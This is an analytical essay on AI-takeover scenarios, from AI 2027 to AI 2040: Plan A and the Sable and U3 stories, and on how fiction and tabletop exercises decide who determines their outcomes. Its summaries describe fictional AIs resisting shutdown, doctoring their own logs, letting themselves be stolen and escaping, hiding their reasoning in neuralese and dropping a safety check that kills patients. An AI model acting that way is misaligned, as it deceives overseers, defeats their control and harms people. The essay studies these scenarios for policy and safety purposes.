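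But the members' votes are unlikely to be independent, because they hear the same briefing, read the same newspaper and, in the case of the officials, work for the same President. Suppose the researchers' briefing has a one-in-four chance of going well. If it does, each member favours slowing with probability 0.7, and if it doesn't, with probability one in six. Average support is still 0.3, but the chance of six votes is now about 21%, nearly all of it from the cases in which the briefing went well. If all ten members follow the President, the President alone decides the outcome, and the chance is 30%.

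Members also talk to one another at the meeting, and one respected official who changes her mind aloud might persuade three colleagues. The arithmetic therefore counts against the meeting being decisive only to the extent that members arrive with their minds made up. If they don't, a single event can still decide the outcome, but that event may be the briefing or a phone call the night before rather than the vote.

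### Pausing alone

OpenBrain's leaders first refuse to pause because a rival is close behind, and real companies have the same worry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs wanted government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify any slowdown.

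Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seems absurd to anyone who understands how much is at stake.

Their complaint fits the slowdown ending, in which the President has to shut down five other projects before OpenBrain can risk being cautious. A public pause could still do more than delay one company's work if rivals took it as a reason to stop too.

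How useful a pause is depends largely on how far behind the next company is. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind. A company with that lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, so its internal decisions matter a great deal. If its rivals are only a month behind, they overtake it before the pause ends.

### The right decision, too late

The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes this by giving OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. It also lets Agent-4 resist being shut down. The story calls these its two main "independent variables" and keeps the original dates so that readers can see what the changes do. It also makes some smaller changes, such as slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent American government.

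As in the original scenario, researchers find evidence against Agent-4 and write a memo, and a whistleblower gives it to the New York Times. This time the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment under Department of Energy supervision. Elara-3 correctly accuses Agent-4 of misalignment, but Agent-4 has altered its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that it can't keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

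He makes the cautious choice, but it doesn't contain the danger. Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, had expected to be caught. Before the memo became public, it had planned to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed. A copy then reached DeepCent, where it allied with the Chinese company's own misaligned AI. After the President's order, Agent-4 spreads to cloud providers and cryptocurrency farms around the world, publishes itself on every platform it can reach, and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries offering help against the United States.

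This scenario shows how much the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on the assumption that Agent-4 will wait for the vote. Six cautious members can save the world if Agent-4 stays where it is until they decide, but if it acts on its own in September, their October meeting comes too late. Agent-4 is clearly the protagonist. It sees the danger, looks for an ally, weighs two routes to power and acts, while the humans mostly respond to what it has already done.

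Also in the background, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the program faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four patients in intensive care die. The deaths lead to protests, an act of Congress and $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. No character chose this sequence of events, but it helps explain why this President has better tests available than the President in the first version of 2027.

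### Stories in which nobody votes

In two other well-known scenarios, people never get a proper chance to decide. One is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, in which a fictional company called OpenEye builds an AI called U3. U3 develops its own aims, reasons in a form that its makers can't follow, and secretly gains control of the computers it runs on. It later pushes the United States and China into war and releases engineered organisms that kill most people. Partway through, Clymer complains that a superhuman character is hard to write, which suggests that U3 is the main character.

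Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a similar story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, working overnight on hard math problems, using an enormous number of chips. That night, Sable works out that its aims differ from Galvanic's and begins to plan. It escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually spreads a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the details as one guess among many and are confident only about the ending.

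In both stories, the decisive moment happens inside a machine, and no human knows about it. If takeover would happen that way, a committee could still prevent it, but only by acting months earlier, before there was a suspicious memo to discuss. The committee would have to deal with causes that these stories mostly keep in the background, such as competition between companies and training methods that shape an AI's behaviour without anyone being able to read its aims.

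### A wise president and a short list of factories

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project wrote in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story "if not for decisive action" by the two governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on 9 July and summarised its proposal as slowing everything down until the world is ready.

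In the decisive moment of Plan A, a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation of AI to China, and China agrees, as Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. The President still has no name, but this time he has a character, and the plan depends on his wisdom.

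His proposal could work partly because few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can control new supply by giving orders to a short list of firms. Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters think inspectors could trace 98.5% of all chips and move them to sites that both countries can monitor. An equally wise president would achieve much less if a hundred small factories could make these chips.

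If China hid the other 1.5% and used it to train a military AI, the forecasters calculate that China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the two countries have to finish their safety work before then. Arms treaties also tend to lapse, as New START, the nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia, did in 2026. These time limits would apply whoever was in office. Even the slow path is fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario, mention that only 8% of Americans in it are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

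Readers soon questioned the story's politics. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, quoted a line in which both presidential candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI. The reader asked why neither candidate simply promises to take over the AI companies, given that the public dislikes them, the legal powers exist, and the simplest dramatic idea usually wins. Another reader thought the story overplays personal diplomacy by having the two leaders work out limits on AI by telephone, since such agreements normally go through officials and procedure. Both readers objected that the story has a president settle what an election campaign or a bureaucracy should settle.

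| Scenario | Who has a name | Who acts without one | What settles the outcome | What stays in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, DeepCent, Agent-4 and the other AIs | The President, the CEO, the General Secretary, a whistleblower, ten committee members | A 6–4 vote, for or against slowing down | China's two-month gap, training that rewards results over honesty, job losses |
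| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Four companies and their AIs | The President, chief executives, safety researchers | Agent-4 lets hackers copy it, so the President's shutdown order fails to contain it | Rivals one month behind, deaths in a hospital, a government with better tests |
| Clymer's story | OpenEye, U3 | Company staff and governments | U3 secretly takes control of its own computers | Competition, reasoning that people can't read |
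| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | Galvanic, Sable | Company staff and people whom Sable uses | Sable forms a plan during one night's run | Training methods that leave an AI's aims unknown |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China | A wise President, two candidates, China's leader | The President proposes a deal and China accepts | A concentrated chip industry, hidden chips, treaties that lapse |

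An AI is the protagonist from early on in Clymer's story, in Yudkowsky and Soares's, and in the one about competing AIs. In *AI 2027*, people drive events until the vote. In the race ending, Agent-4 and its successors then make the plans, and the humans mostly approve them. Even in the slowdown ending, two AIs negotiate the treaty that averts a war, and their governments sign it. Only *AI 2040* keeps human leaders in charge for most of its length, and it is the only one of the five stories that its writers offer as a recommendation.

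The AI Futures Project published three of the five scenarios. In one, a shutdown works; in another, it comes too late; and in the third, two governments act early enough that they don't have to rely on a shutdown. The same group can evidently move the decisive moment from a committee room to a data centre to a summit by changing a few assumptions, most importantly how far behind the rivals are and whether the AI waits for instructions.

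## What do the authors say they changed for the sake of the story?

Several writers of these scenarios have since explained, in interviews and blog posts, which parts they believed and which they changed to make the story work. Some changes, such as inventing a company name, are harmless, but others would affect what a reader should do about AI.

Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, gave the fullest account in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They wrote roughly what they thought was most likely on the largest questions, such as how far the government would get involved, but they had to pick something for the smaller ones, knowing that most of their picks would be wrong.

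### One company for several

In a short note in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. No policy depends on the name, but the note also places the other companies 3–9 months behind, and a good deal depends on that gap. In February 2026 the team reviewed its early predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader replied that even this was too simple, since different companies were ahead at different things.

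A smaller lead makes one company's caution matter less and rules for every company matter more. The team has said nothing to suggest that they widened the gap to improve the plot, and they may have just guessed wrong. But the guess suited the story, because a company well ahead of the others makes a natural protagonist.

### The date that stayed put

The story differs from its writers' beliefs most clearly in its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that outperforms top human experts. Lifland gives both men's past estimates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The table shows the year by which each man thought there was an even chance of AGI.

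| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland drafted a story in which AGI arrives eleven years before his own median. The team had taken the date from Kokotajlo, the lead author, whose median slipped by a year before they published. Kokotajlo has since explained that they considered setting the whole story about a year later, but decided the rewrite would take a lot of extra time without really changing the implications. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change".

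Lifland told Filan that the team could adjust its figures for computing power at any time without much effect on the plot. Moving the date, or making the AI systems improve twice as fast, required a great deal of rewriting. The theft of Agent-2, the leak to the newspaper and the committee's vote all depend on one another's dates, whereas a forecaster can revise a median by changing one number. So the team left the story's date unchanged when the forecast changed.

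Alexander suggested thinking of *AI 2027* as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. Many readers missed this, and news articles later compared the 2027 date with the team's newer medians as though the team had once been confident of 2027 and then backed down. The AI Futures Project called this a mistake but admitted that it had not displayed its medians very prominently.

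Kokotajlo is probably right that a single year would not change much, but ten years might. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander concludes that if things go this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety laws, so the outcome will depend on people inside the companies. He therefore argues that people who care about safety should consider joining AI companies rather than quitting them, though he warns that he hasn't checked the idea with experts. His conclusion depends on a pace he gave roughly a 20% chance.

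It depends more on the speed of the change than on when the change starts. In *AI 2027*, about nine months separate the first superhuman coder from superintelligence, and few legislatures could respond that quickly, whether the change began in 2027 or 2035. The later start would, however, give campaigners eight more years to get laws passed beforehand. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time between the two milestones was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

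The gap between the story's timeline and what Kokotajlo and Lifland believe has also narrowed again. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the original estimates and had expected slower progress, notes that the two drifted towards its view during 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026. By July 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

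### Not strange enough

A story can also be too ordinary. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. A writer who picks the most likely event for each month will never include a strange one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24). He thinks the team probably should have included more strange events. Critics could easily have attacked these, since whichever event the team chose would almost certainly not be the one that happened.

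Yudkowsky and Soares also call their story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its makers, "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect the real future to be full of messy details that would strain belief in a story. They compare describing that future to explaining social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio.

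Here the demands of storytelling seem to have made a story tamer, although Marcus accuses *AI 2027* of reading like a thriller. The omission fits Aristotle's advice that poets should choose the impossible but plausible over the possible but implausible. It doesn't favour any one policy measure, but it is a reason to prefer plans that still work after a surprise, such as an emergency power to halt training that isn't limited to emergencies named in advance.

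### Endings that came hard

Kokotajlo's first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was supposed to continue through the arrival of superintelligence. He told Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he "chickened out" when he reached 2027. In the scenario, AI systems were beginning to automate AI research by then, and he found the result so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter. Four years later, he and his colleagues wrote about the same period month by month in *AI 2027*. They had done more research by then, but they also say in the scenario that they had set themselves an impossible task. They were still uncertain, though a dated sequence of events makes that hard to see.

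The team wrote the hopeful ending second, starting from the same branching point. Lifland told Filan that they added it because they wanted to know what success would look like and to appeal to more readers, and because a single ending might have made them seem surer of disaster than they were.

They tried for some time to write a better version, in which people would survive even if solving alignment took much longer than two or three months. They gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. In the ending they published, the company slows down briefly and its safety work happens to succeed, though nobody can be very confident that it has. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

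This change could mislead a policymaker more than any of the others. Kokotajlo, the lead author, considers the hopeful ending possible but would not rely on it. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said the problem would obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year. Someone who reads both endings might instead conclude that the world needs a cautious committee and a pause of a few months. *AI 2027* does say that the slowdown is not a recommendation, but it says so in a box that readers have to open.

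The failed attempt is informative too. If experienced forecasters can't write a believable story in which governments gain several years, perhaps governments are unlikely to do so. Or perhaps the story is hard to write because gaining that time would take hundreds of small agreements, too many to show in a scene.

### Changes in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, so its writers had to write a government that follows it. Alexander says America is wise "by narrative fiat", and this is the largest liberty in the story. It is a reasonable one, because a plan has to say what a government should do whether or not it will. But readers can't learn from the story how likely a wise government is. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

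Alexander identifies a second liberty near the end of the story. People hand AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, follows soon afterwards. In *Introducing Plan A* he says the timing is "just for narrative flow". If the AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure of their safety work, he thinks people should give them that time.

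He was speaking only for himself. He wrote a little of Plan A, but he and the team decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so he could discuss it more freely. His remark is good evidence of how one contributor understood the ending, but weaker evidence of why the others wrote it that way.

He also reports that the team moved a passage on how to divide up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue because they worried it would put off policymakers in Washington. The change doesn't affect any of the advice for the next decade, but it makes the plan look more conventional than it is.

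Kokotajlo's account of the deal between America and China is more relevant to decisive moments. In Alexander's summary, a president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said that a real deal would not look like two governments signing a big treaty and going home. He compared it to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact about who would do what next. He was describing, at least in part, a process spread across many people and decisions. A government that expects a summit might only draft a proposal, when it would need to train negotiators and set up working groups years in advance.

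He has also changed his mind about the order of events. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. He revised the order because his views on policy changed, not for the sake of the story, but someone who read only the story would still think the international deal should come first.

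### Details the outcome depends on

Anyone writing a story about a scheming AI has to decide what the AI wants. Lifland said that nobody on the team knew what it would want, so they listed hypotheses and chose one. In the one they chose, the AIs come to value knowledge, influence and other things that are useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. He recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The choice could affect policy. An AI that mainly wanted its supervisors' approval might deceive them about its work without planning to replace them, and better supervision might be enough to deal with it.

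The team says that other details hardly matter. *AI 2027* has the AIs kill people with a biological weapon, but Lifland thinks the result is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything. Alexander says the team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion. They included it, although he thinks the outcome would be much the same without it.

Alexander is far more concerned about neuralese, which lets an AI reason in internal numbers instead of words. In the catastrophic ending the AIs use it and nobody can read their plans, while in the hopeful one the company has its AIs reason in English again and accepts a less capable system. Alexander, who helped write the story, hopes that researchers deciding whether to adopt neuralese will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity". For readers who want to know where to intervene, he points to this engineering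 choice, but the story gives it no scene. OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027, seven months before the committee votes, and no character argues about it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim the least for their story. They chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and set it close to the present because a later date would have required inventing more technology. In *Resources for Part II* they say the story isn't a prediction. They would have liked to write ten stories or a hundred, to show how many paths lead to ruin. One alternative they sketch has no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch the problems as they arise, and on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point at which the AIs could push humanity aside if they tried.

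If they are right that almost every path ends in ruin, their advice depends little on which one they describe. But as they acknowledge, a single story can't establish that claim, so the arguments in the first part of the book have to. Clymer makes no comparable statement in his story, apart from the complaint that a superhuman character is hard to write.

AI in Context, which makes videos about AI, retold Sable's story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had to fit the plot and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes and explains that each made the story simpler or closer to present-day systems, and often both. For example, the book's Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips that reasons in strings of numbers, while the video's Sable is many separate copies that reason in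 words.

That is easier to follow, but it also changes the causes. If an AI thinks in words, a company could read its reasoning and might catch it plotting. The company might also play the copies off against one another, as OpenBrain's safety team does with Agent-3. AI in Context presents the change as an advantage, since the danger no longer depends on a new kind of AI. But the best defence may differ between the two versions.

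### Marcus's missing mechanisms

Marcus thinks the team's more serious alteration was to leave out how anyone would build the series of ever better AI systems in *AI 2027*. He says Agent-2 simply happens, "by magic". He also objects to the story's turn to politics.

The technical boxes answer part of this, since the one on neuralese describes a mechanism and the main obstacle to it. A model that reasons in words passes itself one token at a time, usually a word or part of one, and each token holds only about 17 bits of information. Neuralese could pass on more than 1,000 times as much. According to the box, the leading companies had not adopted it because it makes training slow. An ordinary model can learn from every word of a sentence at once, but with neuralese it has to go word by word. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the trade-off to look much better by April 2027, though Marcus may doubt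 that date.

A second box covers iterated distillation and amplification. Developers use extra computing power to get better answers from a model, for example by letting it think for longer or running many copies, and keep only the best ones. Then they train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computing power, and repeat the process. A similar procedure helped the program AlphaGo play Go better than any human. The method works well on tasks with answers that can be checked, as in mathematics and coding.

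Marcus makes his best point here when he asks how anyone could make or check training data on, say, how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. The box deals with the problem in one sentence, which assumes that by 2027 the models have become good enough at judging subjective work. That may well happen, but the rest of the method in the story depends on this assumption.

The explanation is least detailed for Agent-4, the system that turns against its makers. Readers learn how efficient it is and that it came from "substantial algorithmic strides", but not what those strides were. Marcus is right about the gap, but it would be hard to fill, because anyone who could describe a 2027 breakthrough in detail in 2025 could have started building it.

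*AI 2027* also has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security. Alexander says they turn a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. Lifland's account suggests that some influenced the story much more than others. The estimates of computing power went almost directly into it, and the work on goals supplied Agent-4's motives. The team finished the forecasts of timelines and speed later. These helped to space out the milestones but mostly explained reasoning the team had already used.

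Marcus calls the timelines supplement thoughtful. In his reading, it shows at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, and only one of its forecasters was at least 50% confident of that. He also points out that the story needs much more than superhuman coding. None of the five supplements is about politics, so they answer his charge better for the parts of the story about AI than for the scenes with the president.

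A story can be right that something will happen even if it fails to explain how. Some of his own expectations now look wrong. He thought systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years, but the AI Futures Project notes that by September 2025 the coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

### Grading the numbers and the scenes

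The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and found that measurable quantities progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than forecast.

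The 65% is an average over categories, but averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. The graders preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI.

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was the hardest quantity to grade, and it scored very badly. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start. An early trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In another comment, the AI Futures Project (2026) said that the scenario had arguably been marked too harshly. In more recent surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up in coding at 4 times, up from 1.25 times seven months before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses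 those surveys but warns that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The graders judged most of the qualitative claims to be on pace, but they had no scale to measure them against. *AI 2027* predicted that social media would be full of stories about AI agents bungling tasks in hilarious ways. The graders found this "broadly accurate" but did not say how many such stories would have been too few. They acknowledged that another passage, about how companies train their models, was easy to get right because it was already true at publication.

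The grading also covers only 2025, when the story has almost no scenes. OpenBrain builds data centres and trains a model, but the story doesn't show a president worrying or a committee meeting. The first leader whose private thoughts it describes is China's General Secretary, in mid-2026. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had found the scenario farfetched, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. That is a real success, but it gives little support to the vote, because the predictions that came true were mostly about technology and money.

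The scenes will be harder to check, even after their dates have passed. Anyone will be able to see whether a company and the government set up a joint committee, and perhaps how it voted. A memoir might reveal whether the CEO only pretended to be neutral. But the vote was decisive only if events would have gone differently had two members voted the other way, and nobody will be able to observe that.

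It is also hard to judge a prediction that matches events only loosely. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with having predicted "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. Perhaps it did, but "something like" could cover many different disputes, and nobody wrote down in advance how similar a real one would have to be to count.

### What the authors may not have noticed

Authors can report only the changes they remember, and they don't remember everything. When Filan asked why there were two endings, Lifland had to try to recall the main reasons. He also said the team had never worked out in much detail what it was aiming for when choosing between likely and interesting events. When he and Kokotajlo later tried to reconstruct how their research had influenced the story, they could not remember how much it had changed the pace of events.

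The story form may also have influenced the writers. Alexander first read the scenario as a "giant, giant spreadsheet", before he rewrote it. He told Patel that after he had thought about these questions for more than ten years, a specific sequence of events made the danger far more concrete, and an arms race with China suddenly seemed obvious. It would be hard for him to tell whether he had understood the argument properly for the first time or found it more convincing because it had become a story.

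His own contribution is hard to identify for the same reason. He wanted developments to "feel earned", as a novelist would, and Lifland says he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. An event feels earned when earlier events have prepared the reader for it. A writer can prepare the reader by explaining a cause or by planting a hint, and may not notice which he has done. Comparing the spreadsheet with the finished text line by line would reveal more about his changes than another interview would.

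The team doesn't say in any of these statements that it added the committee's vote because the story needed one. Lifland came closest to addressing this when he explained the two endings. He said the team wanted to show the key differences between success and failure, and he immediately called these "decision points". But a key difference could just as well have been a two-year lead over China or a reliable way to read an AI's reasoning. He may have good reasons to expect a decision to matter most, but he spoke as if key differences and decisions were the same thing.

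## Do the decision-makers come from the story or from the analysis behind it?

Lifland's habit of treating key differences as decisions may have begun before anyone wrote a scene. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies or AI systems and decide what to do each turn. These games include a president and a chief executive from the start, and divide time into turns in which they have to choose. If the scenario's decision-makers came from the exercises rather than the storytelling, the team could defend them as results of its research, though the strength of that defence depends on what happens in an exercise.

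### How an exercise runs

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe an early form of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. They had tried it at more than 30 events, with groups of 3 to 70 people. For the first two years, players picked their own roles. Then the designers fixed a list of eight: the president and defence chief of the United States, their counterparts in China, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Alphabet and Tencent. Each player tries to bring about a world that suits their role's goals.

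At the start of each turn, the facilitator tells the players how the world has changed. The players negotiate, then take private actions, such as starting a secret research project or stealing a rival's data, and public ones, such as passing a regulation. The facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes using random numbers. Game designers call this step adjudication. In the eight-player version, each lab has a limited supply of "talent" and rolls one die for every unit it puts into a project. The free-form games usually lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. At the end of the game, the facilitator reveals any remaining secrets, and the players argue about the rulings.

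In one free-form game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%. In a real economy, millions of decisions to hire and fire would produce that figure, but here the facilitator worked it out and announced it. An exercise can include that kind of diffuse process, but usually as news that the players hear between their own moves.

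### From a role list to a cast

The AI Futures Project's exercise is similar but faster. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon with a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. Players took the roles of the President and his chief of staff, and one man played the whole AI safety movement. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice gave him an AI that did not want to harm people but would put its own survival ahead of theirs.

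This game took place after *AI 2027* came out and borrowed its pace. By then the influence could run in both directions, so the game can't show where the scenario's cast came from. Still, the resemblance explains several oddities of the scenario better than storytelling does. For instance, the nameless President has a job and some worries, about what a player needs but less than a novelist would usually supply. The RAND Corporation likewise asks players in its exercises to represent the interests of a post, and they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

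Private moves could explain why the narrator knows so much. When a chief executive promises caution in public but orders more speed in private, the facilitator sees both, and a writer working from the facilitator's notes could report that he "feigns neutrality" without inventing anything. One person also speaks for the AI, so its hundreds of thousands of copies already have a single voice before anyone writes about them.

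A turn becomes a decisive moment almost as easily. Each turn compresses several months of events into half an hour, and every player has to do something by the end of it. This means the game can't represent a change that happens without anyone deciding on it. The freight company slid into using an unsafe system over two years, one copied exemption form at a time, but a player representing that company would have to announce whether it was adopting the system.

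### What the format assumes

So far this favours the rival explanation, since compression happens in the game before it happens in the prose. But the game can't confirm that outcomes depend on a few decision-makers, because anyone who chooses role-play has already assumed something similar. Avin and colleagues cite conditions under which a role-play suits a problem, and one is that the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.

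Evidence supports the method. Avin and colleagues report work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict how real conflicts had turned out. Experts and novices both did terribly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. That is a good reason to use an exercise to predict what a president would say to a rival's offer. But the parties to these conflicts were already known, so we can't learn from the results whether the president's answer would matter.

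Drama also affected the game's design. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and left out "more detached viewpoints" that would bring out systemic causes. They also sped up the timeline, partly because role-plays are best at exploring large changes, partly because officials would need preparation if such changes came within decades, and partly to make the game "more engaging and dramatic". They warn players about this bias after every game. Even so, a scenario writer who borrowed the short timeline from an exercise would be using one chosen partly for dramatic effect.

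Exercises are more informative than any single story because they can be repeated. In almost all of the early eight-player games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years to identify recurring patterns. One of these, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), was a race in which companies stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. If group after group ends up racing, the pressures of the role probably matter more than the person in it. Readers can't make that comparison from a scenario that follows one chief executive through one race.

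### A committee whose advice changes nothing

RAND, where Herman Kahn once worked, now runs many exercises. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the American president, while the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Some players had held senior government posts, but in one run nine of the twelve were junior analysts.

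In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second, a week later, investigators have traced it to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. The committee recommends a response each time. But RAND's staff write both turns in advance, so a group's advice in the first turn doesn't change what it faces in the second.

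This exercise is about as close as one could come to *AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee, with a few senior people in a room during an emergency, yet nothing they decide settles the outcome. A list of roles can provide the characters, but a decisive moment also requires rules that let a choice change what follows.

The written results differ even more from a story. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and America would have to forestall further Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought America would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They doubted America could do both. A scenario writer could have the president guess who was responsible. Smith and colleagues conclude instead that the government should be able to trace such attacks quickly. They also list measures that players favoured whoever was to blame, including isolating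 data centres that might be compromised. These recommendations concern equipment and skills that somebody would have to build well before the meeting.

The comparison is imperfect because RAND writes for officials who want to know what to prepare, while the AI Futures Project also wants a wide readership. RAND also focuses on emergencies because Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises and specific incidents than through rules made beforehand. One could test this forecast against the history of aviation or nuclear power policy. If it is right, emergency meetings belong in a scenario whether or not they make good scenes.

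RAND has since held exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the government has publicly funded the company whose model causes the trouble, so acting against the company means admitting a failure. Then a second, equally capable model appears that has few safety limits and is free for anyone to download. The government loses its leverage over the first company, although none of the players has made a mistake.

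### "What happens next?"

Deciders might also belong in a scenario because they help test a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends taking a proposal, writing a plausible future in which it makes the world better, and asking at every step what happens next. Vague proposals tend to fail early. Someone who wants to retrain office workers displaced by AI has to name the jobs they would move into and say how long it would take before AI could do those too. Anyone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with a one-year lead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the essay quotes, asks whether the plan is to sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth.

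The best example comes from the team's work on the scenario that became *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. When they tried to write this, they saw that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither country could check that the other had stopped, and much of the technology for checking did not exist. Writing a timeline exposed a gap that the recommendation "negotiate a pause" can hide, because the negotiators would have been discussing inspections that nobody could carry out. So the team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed what they thought governments should prioritise now.

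Writing a concrete scenario clearly helped here, but it exposed a missing technology, not a missing decision-maker. The team noticed the gap because events had to happen in a possible order, and a timetable without characters has an order too. Some RAND groups do something similar when they "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it. Two groups used backcasting to discuss how to fit shutdown switches to a wide range of networked products.

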